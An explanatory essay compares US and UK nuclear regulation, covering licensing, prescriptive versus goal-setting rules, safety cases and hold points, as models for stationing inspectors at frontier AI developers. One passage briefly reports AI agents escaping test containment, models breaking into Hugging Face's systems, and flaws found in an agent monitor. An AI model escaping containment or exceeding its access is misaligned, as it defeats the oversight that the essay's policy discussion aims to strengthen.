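# US and UK nuclear regulation as models for placing inspectors inside AI companies

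## The two nuclear regulators and why AI policy writers cite them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US agency responsible for the safety of civil nuclear power. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does much the same job in Great Britain. Both license companies to run nuclear plants, inspect the plants, and can step in when one falls short. The NRC relies heavily on detailed rules and keeps its own inspectors at every operating plant. ONR instead sets broader duties, expects each company to make the case that its plant is safe, and assigns inspectors who visit the plant but aren't based there.

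People who want outsiders stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced AI systems often cite nuclear power as a precedent. They are usually thinking of the American inspectors, but some of their proposals look closer to British practice.

### Operators, licences and regulators

A nuclear power plant uses the heat from splitting atoms to make steam that turns a generator. The fuel stays hot and intensely radioactive even after the reaction stops. If the plant loses cooling, the fuel can therefore melt and, in the worst case, release radioactive material well beyond the site.

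The operator is the company that runs a nuclear plant. A licence is the legal permission to run it, with conditions the operator must meet. The regulator is the public body that grants the licence, checks whether the operator is complying with it, and decides what to do if not. The operator remains responsible for safety.

A US licence sets the maximum heat that a reactor may produce. An operator that wants more electricity from the same reactor must first ask the NRC to raise that limit. Companies have made such requests since the 1970s, and the approved increases add up to the output of about six large reactors, according to *Nuclear Reactors*, a chapter of the NRC's information digest. A first US licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. A British licence covers a site and lasts for the life of the installation, including the long period after it stops generating.

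### What the NRC and ONR cover

The United States had 94 operating commercial reactors at 54 plants in 28 states in March 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *U.S. nuclear industry*. Some NRC documents give 95 because they include Palisades in Michigan, which closed in 2022. Palisades came back under the agency's oversight programme in 2025 without having restarted, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC also regulates about 30 research and test reactors, most of them at universities, along with nuclear materials in medicine and industry and the handling of radioactive waste. A five-member commission heads the agency.

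The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), which covers April to June, projects a workforce of about 2,450 full-time equivalents for the fiscal year ending in September 2026. In the first nine months of that fiscal year, the NRC hired 72 people and lost 357.

ONR is much smaller. It employed an average of 658 full-time equivalents in the year to March 2026, down from 668 the year before, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Its remit is wide for that number of people, covering nuclear safety, the security of civil nuclear sites, workplace safety on those sites, the transport of radioactive material, and safeguards, which means accounting for nuclear material so that none is diverted to weapons. The regulator counted 37 licensed sites in its *Office for Nuclear Regulation Corporate Plan 2025 to 2026*, while the Institute for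 Government, a London think tank, gives 36 in its explainer *Office for Nuclear Regulation*. The sites include working power stations, closed stations whose fuel is being removed, factories, the waste and plutonium complex at Sellafield in north-west England, and defence sites.

Nuclear companies pay for much of their own oversight. Fee-based funds make up about $929 million of the NRC's $1.0 billion budget for fiscal 2026, and ONR also charges the operators it oversees. But the inspectors work for the regulators. This distinction between funding oversight and employing the inspectors also matters for the evaluators that AI companies invite in.

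### Where the two came from

The NRC exists because Congress decided that one agency should not both promote nuclear power and police it. Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and the commission had both jobs by 1954, when a new Atomic Energy Act opened the way to commercial reactors. The NRC's *Our History* describes the commission's task as protecting the public without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry. During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the commission should be split.

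President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The law divided the Atomic Energy Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy. The NRC opened on 19 January 1975. In March 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about half of one reactor's core. There was no large release of radiation, but the accident had grown out of small equipment failures, and the NRC afterwards paid far more attention to how operators train their staff and to each plant's day-to-day operating record.

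Britain built its first reactors before it had a system for licensing them. Parliament passed a Nuclear Installations Act in 1959 and consolidated the law in the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*. Under the 1965 Act, nobody may operate a nuclear plant on a site without a site licence, and only a corporate body can hold one. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 then added a general duty that applies far beyond nuclear power. It requires employers to reduce risks to their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Much of the British approach grows out of that phrase, which sets a standard but leaves open how employers meet it.

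For decades the nuclear inspectors sat inside the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator. In 2007 the government began to bring other nuclear functions together with them, and on 1 April 2014 ONR became a statutory corporation, a public body with its own legal existence, under the Energy Act 2013. The merger combined the nuclear safety inspectors, the civil nuclear security office, the safeguards office and the team responsible for transporting radioactive material, according to *Legal framework of nuclear power*, a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. The UK government's *ONR Policy Brief* lists as a benefit that ONR would gain flexibility over its finances and employment terms, and so could meet its need for staff.

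Conflict of interest drove the American reform far more than the British one, but it may yet become an issue in Britain. ONR (2026) reported in July that its sponsorship within government would move on 1 August from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which is also responsible for getting new reactors built. Sponsorship is an administrative tie, and ONR remains an independent regulator in law. Still, its sponsoring ministry now also wants the industry to grow, an arrangement similar to the one that led to the American reform in the 1970s.

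Both systems are changing, which makes them harder to copy, and a proposal based on the NRC as it stood in 2024 may be out of date. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing and trim its oversight of plants to what credible risks justify. The agency reorganised itself in June 2026, has a new optional set of licensing rules for advanced reactors, and rewrote its basic inspection programme to take effect in July. In Britain, a government-commissioned review under the economist John Fingleton concluded in November 2025 that overlapping regulators and excessive caution had helped make the country "the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects". The Institute for Government notes that the review wanted ONR to become the lead regulator, and ONR has begun to take on that role.

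### Four terms

Most people have met the main ideas of safety regulation under other names. Take a public swimming pool.

Under prescriptive regulation, the regulator specifies the design, limit or procedure the operator must use. For example, it might require a swimming pool to have one lifeguard for a set number of swimmers and to keep its chlorine within a set range.

Under goal-setting regulation, the regulator sets the outcome and the operator chooses and justifies the means. A swimming pool manager, for example, must keep the risk of drowning as low as is reasonably practicable, and must be able to justify to an inspector why she uses two lifeguards and an underwater camera instead of three lifeguards.

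Under permissioning, an operator may not start or continue specified activities without the regulator's agreement. For example, a swimming pool under such a rule would stay shut after a refit until a council official signed it off.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting. For example, a swimming pool manager would set out what could go wrong, the safeguards against it, and the timed rescue drills that show the safeguards work, for that particular pool and number of swimmers. If she installs a wave machine, she has to make the argument again.

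A regulator can withhold permission until the operator has met every requirement on a detailed list, or until the operator has made a convincing safety case. Calling the US regime prescriptive and the UK regime goal-setting is fair shorthand, but the two overlap somewhat. An American company cannot run a reactor without a licence, and a British site licence carries 36 legally binding conditions.

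None of these terms determines where an inspector works. A resident inspector is an NRC employee whose permanent workplace is one nuclear plant, and the agency has kept resident inspectors at US plants since the late 1970s, with at least two at each. ONR's site inspectors are assigned to particular sites but are not permanently based there. In principle, either country could adopt the other's arrangement without changing its rules. American inspectors could visit from a regional office and check the same operating limits, and British inspectors could be based at Sellafield and read the same safety cases there.

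### Why AI companies came into it

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write software, analyse documents and carry out many other tasks without separate training for each. Outside testers have mostly examined the models before release, through the same kind of remote connection that paying customers' software uses. Testers learn very little this way about how the company uses a model internally, where staff may have it write code and run experiments, often as an "agent" that works through a long task on its own with access to computer systems.

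Events in 2026 drew attention to that gap. Agents in internal tests escaped their closed environments and reached the open internet, and in one case OpenAI's models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) connects such incidents to weaknesses in the developers' own monitoring and containment, which no outsider had previously examined in any depth. Some outside scrutiny had already begun in March, when one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done, though they could not query the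 model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's. That promise leaves open, among other things, how long the evaluators will stay, what they may see and what happens if the company ignores them.

Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing among the industries where outsiders already inspect on site. Nuclear power gets so much of the attention partly because an accident can hurt people who have nothing to do with the company. Plants are also complicated enough that periodic paperwork gives a poor picture of them, and conditions can worsen between visits. There are few enough operators that a government can watch each one continuously. Anyone who believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe will see the same features in the handful of companies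 building it.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Nuclear engineers have decades of operating experience and shared measures of danger, such as core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's fuel is severely damaged. AI researchers have no agreed equivalent. An NRC inspector who finds a pump out of service can look up how long the plant may run without it, but no one has written such a rule for an AI agent that has started evading its monitor. This is a reason not to copy the American rule book, but it is less clearly a reason to do without inspectors, because people on site with broad rights to ask questions may be more useful where there are fewer rules. Much of a reactor is also physical equipment that inspectors can examine in person, whereas an AI developer's safeguards consist largely of software and records, which they could in principle examine remotely.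 Charnock and colleagues answer that working on site gives evaluators more context and lets the company keep tighter control of sensitive systems.

A call for "resident inspectors" at AI companies leaves open which parts of the American or British regime it would copy. It might mean an inspector who works in the company's building and can enter most of it, binding rules for that inspector to check the company against, or a government that can hold back a new model until the company has shown it is safe enough. Each of these can exist without the others, and the British system already operates without inspectors based on site. The inspector might be a civil servant, as at an American plant, or might work for a non-profit under an agreement with the company.

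## Detailed US rules and UK goals

An American reactor operator can look up a great many of its obligations in a published code, while many of a British operator's most important limits are in documents its own engineers wrote. The legal texts mostly support this contrast, but the difference is much smaller in the control room, where staff in both countries work to fixed limits and face deadlines when equipment breaks.

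### What the US rules contain

The NRC's regulations are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agency rules. Part 50 covers licensing, and nearly every operating American plant holds its licence under it. Some Part 50 requirements give the company much more discretion than others.

Appendix A to Part 50 contains the General Design Criteria, 55 minimum requirements for a reactor's main features. Several are closer to goals than to detailed rules. Under Criterion 17, a plant must have electricity from the grid and from its own supply, and its own supply must still work after any single component fails. Criterion 35 requires "abundant" cooling of the core in an emergency but gives no figure.

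Appendix B covers quality assurance, the checks a company uses to make sure its equipment and work match the design. Its 18 criteria date from 1970 and cover areas such as design changes, purchasing, testing and audits. Each company writes its own programme to meet them, and the NRC holds it to that programme.

Section 50.46 sets the numerical limits that Criterion 35 lacks. A reactor's uranium fuel sits in thin metal tubes called cladding. If a pipe breaks and cooling water escapes, the tubes heat up, react with steam and turn brittle, and they may shatter when cold water returns. The section therefore limits the peak cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and oxidation to 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness, according to *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* in eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. It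 also requires, without giving numbers, that the core stay in a shape that water can cool and that its temperature remain "acceptably low" afterwards.

The NRC sets the 2,200 °F limit, and the company must show by calculation that its plant would stay below it. The company models a range of pipe breaks, up to complete rupture of the reactor's largest pipe, and must account for the uncertainty in its model. If it finds an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, it must tell the NRC within 30 days.

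Technical specifications are the operating limits written into a reactor's licence. They include safety limits on quantities such as pressure, the minimum equipment that must be working, and the tests staff must run on it. A company that exceeds a safety limit must shut the reactor down and can't restart it without the NRC's agreement.

### What the UK conditions contain

ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to nuclear site licences. Most are short, and many require the company to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for things such as training, incident reporting or changes to the plant. Condition 28 requires arrangements for regularly inspecting, maintaining and testing any equipment that may affect safety. The company decides which equipment that covers and how often to test it, writes its decisions down and must then keep to them. Skipping a test it has set for itself is a breach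 of its licence.

Companies also have to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, a duty regulators usually call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The meaning comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble needed to remove it are grossly disproportionate to the risk. A nuclear company might therefore have to install a safety measure that costs £3 million and prevents an expected £1 million of harm, even though the measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The courts have never fixed the ratio at which cost becomes grossly disproportionate. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

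Inspectors judge a company's case against ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles*, a published handbook written for the regulator's own staff. For the risk that an accident at the site kills a particular person living nearby, the handbook sets a "basic safety level" of 1 in 10,000 a year and a "basic safety objective" of 1 in a million a year. ONR expects a new plant to do better than the basic safety level. Once a plant has reached the objective, inspectors will not normally press for further reductions in risk, although the company's ALARP duty continues. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the two figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

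In practice, an inspector is likely to begin with the simpler question of whether the company has followed relevant good practice, meaning the standards that the regulator accepts as satisfying the law in a similar situation. These come from ONR's technical guides, international nuclear standards, engineering codes and the way comparable plants are run.

### One broken generator in each country

The pumps that cool a reactor's fuel after shutdown need electricity. If a storm cuts the plant off from the grid, diesel generators start up and power the pumps. Suppose a plant has two of these generators, as many American reactors do, and one fails a test on Monday morning.

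In the United States, staff consult the technical specifications, which set limits on how the plant may run. Under eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the company derives these limits from its own safety analysis and proposes them when it applies for its licence, and the NRC may add others. They include "limiting conditions for operation", the lowest levels of equipment performance required to run the plant safely. When the plant drops below one of these levels, the company must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow. The NRC explained in a 1980 letter to licensees that the limits generally require every duplicate part of a safety system to be working, so that a single failure cannot disable the whole system.

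The NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors, a common American type, allow 72 hours to repair one backup generator. Staff must check within an hour that the lines from the grid are available, and again every eight hours. Within 24 hours they must confirm that the other generator doesn't have the same fault, or start it to show that it runs. If the first generator is still broken after 72 hours, they must shut down the reactor within the next six hours and bring it to a cold state within 36. A plant manager can't extend the 72 hours. The company must apply to the NRC for a licence amendment, and members of the public may ask for a hearing. Some plants have had the limit extended to 14 days this way.

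The British licence conditions do not set a repair time for the generator. Under condition 23, the company must produce a safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and identify in it the limits that keep the operation safe, known as operating rules. The company's engineers work out how long the plant may run without the generator, given how many others it has and what else could supply the power. EDF, which runs Britain's operating nuclear power stations, calls its detailed limits technical specifications too.

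The company must obey the operating rules it sets. If the repair takes too long, staff must do whatever the company's documents require, which may well mean shutting down. Condition 27 separately forbids running a plant without "suitable and sufficient" safety equipment in good working order. The ALARP duty also continues during the repair, so an inspector could ask why the company didn't bring in a temporary generator, even if the company was still within its own time limit. American companies have a narrower duty to assess and manage the added risk before they take equipment out for maintenance.

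The two systems differ more when the company wants to change the limit. A British company can change many of its limits itself, after a review by staff who did not write the change. But ONR can specify particular operating rules that the company can't change without ONR's approval, much as the company can't pass a hold point without ONR's permission. An American company must ask the NRC for approval every time it wants to change its technical specifications. Outsiders can follow the American process more easily, because the NRC publishes each plant's specifications, while British safety cases mostly stay with the company and the regulator.

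### Where the contrast breaks down

The NRC has used goals for decades. Its maintenance rule, adopted in 1991, lets companies set performance goals for important equipment and requires them to act when the equipment falls short. Since 1998, Regulatory Guide 1.174 has shown companies how to support a licence change with risk estimates. Under the guide, an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million a year counts as very small.

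A companion guide applies the same idea to repair times, and some companies have used this method to obtain 14 days for a generator. The calculation is simple:

added chance of core damage = increase in yearly risk while the generator is out × days out ÷ 365

If losing the generator raises a plant's core damage frequency by 3 in 100,000 a year, a three-day repair adds about a 1 in 4 million chance of core damage. The guide's threshold is 1 in a million, which this plant would reach after about 12 days without the generator. The company's licence still contains a fixed number, but the company had to justify it.

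The NRC went further in March 2026, when it approved Part 53, a voluntary set of licensing rules it had been preparing for years. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) explains that companies choosing Part 53 propose their own risk measures and targets, and that the risk assessment also shapes their emergency and security plans. They must still have technical specifications, according to eCFR's *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*.

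British goals can become rules in practice. A company may depart from relevant good practice if it can show that its alternative is as good, but showing this takes time and money, and the inspector may not agree. Most companies therefore have a strong reason to follow the guidance. Once enough of them do, it works much like a rule, though it never went through the formal rule-making that American law requires. Britain also has numerical limits, such as the one that normally prevents a radiation worker from receiving more than 20 millisieverts in a year.

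So "prescriptive" and "goal-setting" describe individual requirements better than they describe countries. Somebody still has to decide who picks the number for each requirement, and the arguments for each style matter for that decision.

### The case for each, and against

With a detailed rule, a company knows what it must do, and an inspector can quickly check whether it has done it. Neither has to be an expert in all the analysis behind the rule. A fixed limit also helps when a manager who is losing money wants to persuade others that continuing for one more day is safe.

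Detailed rules can lead people to mistake compliance for safety. John Kemeny's presidential commission made this criticism after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, warning that regulations could become so voluminous and complex that they would work against safety.

Rules also go out of date. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted the cladding limits in January 1974, and the NRC took them over a year later. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), the NRC proposed replacing them because researchers had found new ways the metal could turn brittle. NRC staff sent the commissioners a finished version in 2016 (McCree, *Draft Final Rule*), but the 2,200 °F limit was still in force in July 2026. The NRC has also refused two petitions from a member of the public, Mark Edward Leyse, who argued that test data called parts of its cooling rules into question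 (NRC, *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*).

A slow process can also protect the public, because a company can't quickly get a limit relaxed either. I think this is a fair defense of detailed rules for a technology that changes slowly, but a poor one for a technology that changes every few months.

The case for goals is that the company knows its own plant better than the regulator does, and should have to understand why the plant is safe. Under goals, it can't defend itself by saying it followed every rule, and it can use a new design without waiting for the rules to change.

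Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to miss or explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would have engineers assume instead that the system is dangerous and look for ways it could hurt someone. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work.

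One of her examples was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the crash. Many people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years.

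Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method, but with shorter documents, prepared by people close to the aircraft, and a new name, "risk cases". Another reply is that the Nimrod had no independent regulator with the power to ground it, while ONR can refuse permission to a nuclear company. That is true, but this safeguard depends heavily on ONR's specialists not being too easily persuaded by the documents they read. American regulation has the same problem, because a US company also writes a long safety analysis arguing that its plant is safe, and derives its technical specifications from it.

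Serious reactor accidents are too rare for their numbers to show whether detailed rules or goals are safer. Governments have instead been acting on complaints about cost and delay.

### What had changed by late 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 gave the NRC nine months to propose a revision of its rules and 18 months to finish it, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The second deadline fell in November 2026. The main proposal runs to 553 pages and contains 17 sets of changes. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that it only came out on 1 July 2026, and that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said then that he hoped to have a final version before the commission around the end of the year or early in 2027.

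Several of them would move American practice towards the British model. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let companies propose alternatives to fixed limits without applying for an exemption, and depart from the General Design Criteria if they justified it in their application. Companies could also use risk estimates to show that a change to a plant is too small to need the NRC's approval in advance, provided it adds less than 1 in 2 million a year to the core damage frequency. Those building further copies of an existing plant could use a simpler alternative to Appendix B.

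The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, supported the proposal but warned in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) that dropping prescriptive rules could create new weaknesses, and that the speed of the work could leave contradictions. It also questioned draft guidance that would treat any plant that complies with Part 50 as having enough layers of protection. The committee argued that this is true of the large water-cooled reactors the rules were written for, but isn't evident for new designs with little operating experience.

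On radiation doses, the NRC is moving the other way. It has proposed dropping the requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", the closest US equivalent of ALARP, and relying on explicit numerical limits with graded controls. Officials told reporters that the requirement had led to open-ended and subjective expectations at very low doses. Companies that prefer certainty might well agree. British regulators would recognise that description in their own approach, but would consider some of the open-endedness intentional.

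A second broad proposal, in September, would relax earthquake design requirements for lower-risk equipment and cut routine reporting, among other changes (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The changes the NRC had finished by mid-November were narrower. Besides Part 53, they included new hearing procedures and an October rule that lets companies reuse safety data from military and Department of Energy demonstration reactors. Some commenters feared the October rule would weaken independent review, and the NRC replied that applicants must still meet all its requirements (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). The two broad proposals have not yet changed the limits at any operating plant.

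I worry more about the NRC's staff than about the wording of its rules. Flexible rules need experienced staff who can tell a good argument from a bad one, and the NRC has been losing them. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced. In November the NRC also moved to limit its advisory committee's reviews to those required by law, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). That change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

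Britain has changed less. The Fingleton review recommended a lead regulator and clearer limits on how far a company must go to reduce a risk that is already small, but it did not propose an American-style rule book. The government quickly accepted the recommendations in principle. ONR's new role as lead regulator changes who coordinates decisions more than it changes what a safety case must contain.

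### Starting with principles for frontier AI

AI regulators would be starting with far less experience than either nuclear agency has. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend beginning with high-level principles and moving towards specific rules over time. A principle might be that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test each model for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol. Requirements can also fall between the two, and the right level of detail can differ from one requirement to the next.

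They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and they extend this idea to regulators working in the developers' offices. Governments must also urgently build up their own expertise. Without this oversight and expertise, principles come close to letting developers regulate themselves.

Schuett and colleagues are open about what they are assuming:

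- The risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are the best placed to invent better practices, but their incentives don't match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information, and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the regulator will accept.

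Someone who rejects these assumptions may have good reason to want more rules from the start. If researchers came to agree on how to measure a dangerous capability and which safeguards work, a fixed test would be easier to enforce and harder to dispute. The case for rules would also be stronger if developers used the freedom that goals give them to do as little as possible.

I think the weakest assumption is that regulators are better at judging practices than at writing rules. Leveson's criticism applies to it. A regulator with a small staff may struggle to find the flaw in a long, confidently written document from a company that knows much more than it does. Writing a rule also takes expertise, but the regulator can borrow experts for a few months to do that, while it needs people who can judge safety cases every time a developer changes something important.

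American nuclear history gives some support to the order they recommend. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed its early reactors largely case by case and adopted the General Design Criteria only in 1971, after it had gained some experience to base them on. But the current rewrite of the US rules shows that regulators may move away from detailed rules again when the technology changes, and AI changes much faster than reactors do.

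Regulators also needn't wait for a complete set of rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could already be specific, and the British generator example suggests a way to get others. A developer could write down how long its AI agents may keep working when the system that monitors them is down, and explain why. The regulator could then hold the developer to that limit and require it to ask before extending it.

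## What an operator may not do without permission

Nuclear companies in both countries need the regulator's permission at certain points, but not always the same ones. The NRC makes its main decisions before a plant first runs, and again whenever a company wants to change its licence. ONR grants a site licence early and can still block later steps, including some that American companies can take without permission.

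| Step | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Start building | Construction permit, or one combined licence to build and run | Site licence, then ONR's consent for the stages it chooses |
| Load the first fuel | Operating licence, or an NRC finding that the plant passed its agreed checks | ONR's consent |
| Change the plant | Licence amendment if the change meets any of eight tests | ONR's agreement for the changes that matter most to safety |
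| Restart after routine maintenance | No permission needed | ONR's consent, at power reactors |
| Keep running for decades | Licence renewal after 40 years, then every 20 | A full safety review every ten years |

### Two American routes to a running reactor

Licensing under Part 50 of the NRC's rules has two main steps. A company gets a construction permit based on a preliminary safety analysis, builds the plant, and then applies for an operating licence with the final analysis. Its engineers can finish the design during construction, but the company may spend billions of dollars before it knows whether it can run the plant. The Long Island Lighting Company had largely finished its Shoreham plant in New York by 1984, but county and state officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The dispute kept the plant from running at full power for years, and in 1989 the company agreed to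 close it.

The NRC adopted Part 52 that same year to settle such arguments earlier. It lets a company apply for a combined licence, which is a construction permit and an operating licence in one. The application must be detailed enough for the commission to decide every safety question it has to resolve before issuing the licence. The licence then lists the "inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria" that the finished plant must satisfy. Each item pairs a check with the result needed to pass, such as a pump test that must show at least a stated flow.

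eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* sets the timetable for the last steps. At least 270 days before loading fuel, the company tells the NRC the expected date. At least 180 days before loading, the NRC publishes a notice, and people whose interests the plant may affect have 60 days to ask for a hearing. They must make an initial showing that the plant has failed or will fail one of its criteria, and that the failure would undermine the protection of the public. They can't use this hearing to argue that the criteria were too weak. The commission can let the plant run during the hearing if it finds that the public would be adequately protected in the meantime.

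The company may not operate the reactor until the commission finds that the plant meets the criteria. Part 53, the newer voluntary route, keeps this rule.

### Vogtle 3

Southern Nuclear, which runs the Vogtle plant in Georgia, applied in March 2008 for a combined licence for two new reactors. The NRC issued it in February 2012 after a 4–1 vote. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against it because he wanted a binding commitment to apply the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima accident to the reactors before they began operating.

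Southern needed well over a hundred licence amendments during construction, because the builders kept finding details that did not work as drawn. To avoid stopping work each time, the NRC let the company go ahead with some changes while their approval was pending. If the NRC then refused, Southern would have to undo the work at its own expense.

Unit 3 had to pass 398 checks. Southern finished submitting the evidence on 29 July 2022, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC’s Approval to Begin Operation*, and the NRC announced its finding on 3 August. The NRC could respond within five days because its staff had been reviewing the submissions and inspecting the site as the work progressed. Southern loaded the fuel in October 2022, and the reactor entered commercial service on 31 July 2023, about seven years later than first planned.

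### Changes an American company may make alone

Staff at a running plant constantly replace valves, rewrite procedures and install new electronics, and the NRC could not review every change. Section 50.59 of its rules therefore sets out which changes companies may make without its approval. For any change outside the technical specifications, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* lists eight criteria, and a company must apply for a license amendment if its change meets any one of them.

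Four of the tests cover changes that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident the company has already analysed, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of such an accident or malfunction. Two more cover changes that could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed. The last two cover changes that exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and changes that depart from the calculation methods in the plant's safety analysis.

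The company applies the tests itself. It must keep a written explanation of why each change did not need permission, and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every two years. The phrase "more than minimal" dates from a 1999 revision. Before that, companies had to decide whether a change raised an "unreviewed safety question" (NRC 1999), and even a tiny increase in risk could require permission. The risk threshold that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would loosen the test further.

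Letting operators judge whether a change needs approval can go wrong, and the best-known example is the San Onofre plant in California. Southern California Edison replaced the plant's four steam generators in 2010 and 2011. It decided for itself, under section 50.59, that the new design did not need the NRC's approval, although it did ask for some related changes to its technical specifications. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of other tubes. The company closed both reactors for good in 2013. A full NRC review might not have caught the fault, which came from errors in the manufacturer's computer model of how steam would flow past the tubes.

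### How ONR says yes

A British site licence lets a company be the operator of a nuclear site. It does not by itself let the company pour the concrete for a reactor or start one up. Those permissions come through the licence conditions, and ONR has several kinds of them:

- **Consent** lets the company begin a specified activity, such as the next stage of construction.
- **Approval** fixes a document or procedure, so that the company can't alter it unless ONR approves the alteration.
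- **Agreement** usually comes from the company's own procedures, which commit it to wait for ONR's written agreement before it does certain things.
- **Direction** is an order, for instance to shut down a particular operation.

ONR doesn't have to use all of these on every project. Condition 19 covers the construction of new plant, condition 21 covers commissioning (testing the plant and bringing it into use), and condition 22 covers changes to an existing plant. Under each, the company divides the work into stages where that makes sense, and ONR may specify that the company can't start the next stage without its consent. A step that needs this consent is called a hold point. ONR tends to put hold points where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as the pouring of a reactor's foundations, or where the danger rises sharply, such as the first loading of fuel. A simple building on the same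 site might have none.

The company sorts proposed changes to a running plant by how badly safety would suffer if the change were poorly designed or carried out. It sends the most serious category to ONR for agreement, and its own reviewers deal with the rest. This resembles section 50.59, but in Britain the company writes the sorting rules, and ONR checks them and can ask to see any proposal.

Condition 30 lets ONR require a company to get consent before restarting a reactor after a regular shutdown for inspection and maintenance, and ONR does require this at Britain's power stations. The US has no equivalent, so a plant there that has finished refuelling and meets its technical specifications can restart without the NRC's consent, unless the NRC has intervened for some other reason.

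Needing permission to restart can keep a reactor shut for years. In March 2018 EDF shut down one of the two reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland and found more cracks in the core's graphite bricks than the safety case allowed for. EDF spent more than two years inspecting bricks and writing a new safety case. No British rule sets a limit on cracked bricks, so EDF had to propose one and persuade ONR's graphite specialists that it was safe. In August 2020 ONR agreed that the reactor could run again, but only for about six months' worth of output before another inspection. The station closed in January 2022.

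### Hinkley Point C

Hinkley Point C, in Somerset, will have two reactors of a French design called the EPR. Starting in 2007, its developers put the design through the UK's Generic Design Assessment, a voluntary review that regulators carry out before anyone has committed to a site. EDF's project company applied for a site licence in July 2011, and ONR granted one in November 2012. The design passed its generic assessment the following month.

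Those two decisions alone allowed little of the plant's nuclear construction to start. In March 2017 ONR gave its first consent for construction, covering the first safety-related concrete. A second consent in November 2018 let the company pour the base of the first reactor building, which it did that December. The company needs further permissions before it can load fuel and start the reactor.

ONR and the company do most of their arguing before the formal request. They agree on a schedule of documents, and ONR's specialists read drafts, ask questions and visit the company and its suppliers. The specialists tell the company what is missing, and it revises the case. Late in 2017, for example, well before the second consent, ONR inspected how the company was overseeing its suppliers and told it to correct several shortcomings. ONR has usually settled its main objections by the time the formal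 application arrives, so it rarely has to refuse, and the number of refusals is a poor measure of how strict it is.

This works well when the company has good reason to be candid early on. However, outsiders see little of the negotiation that precedes ONR's decisions, although ONR publishes reports explaining them. The NRC, by contrast, publishes most of its written questions and the company's answers. Inspectors who have spent two years helping a company improve its case may also find it hard to reject it.

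### Using each other's reviews

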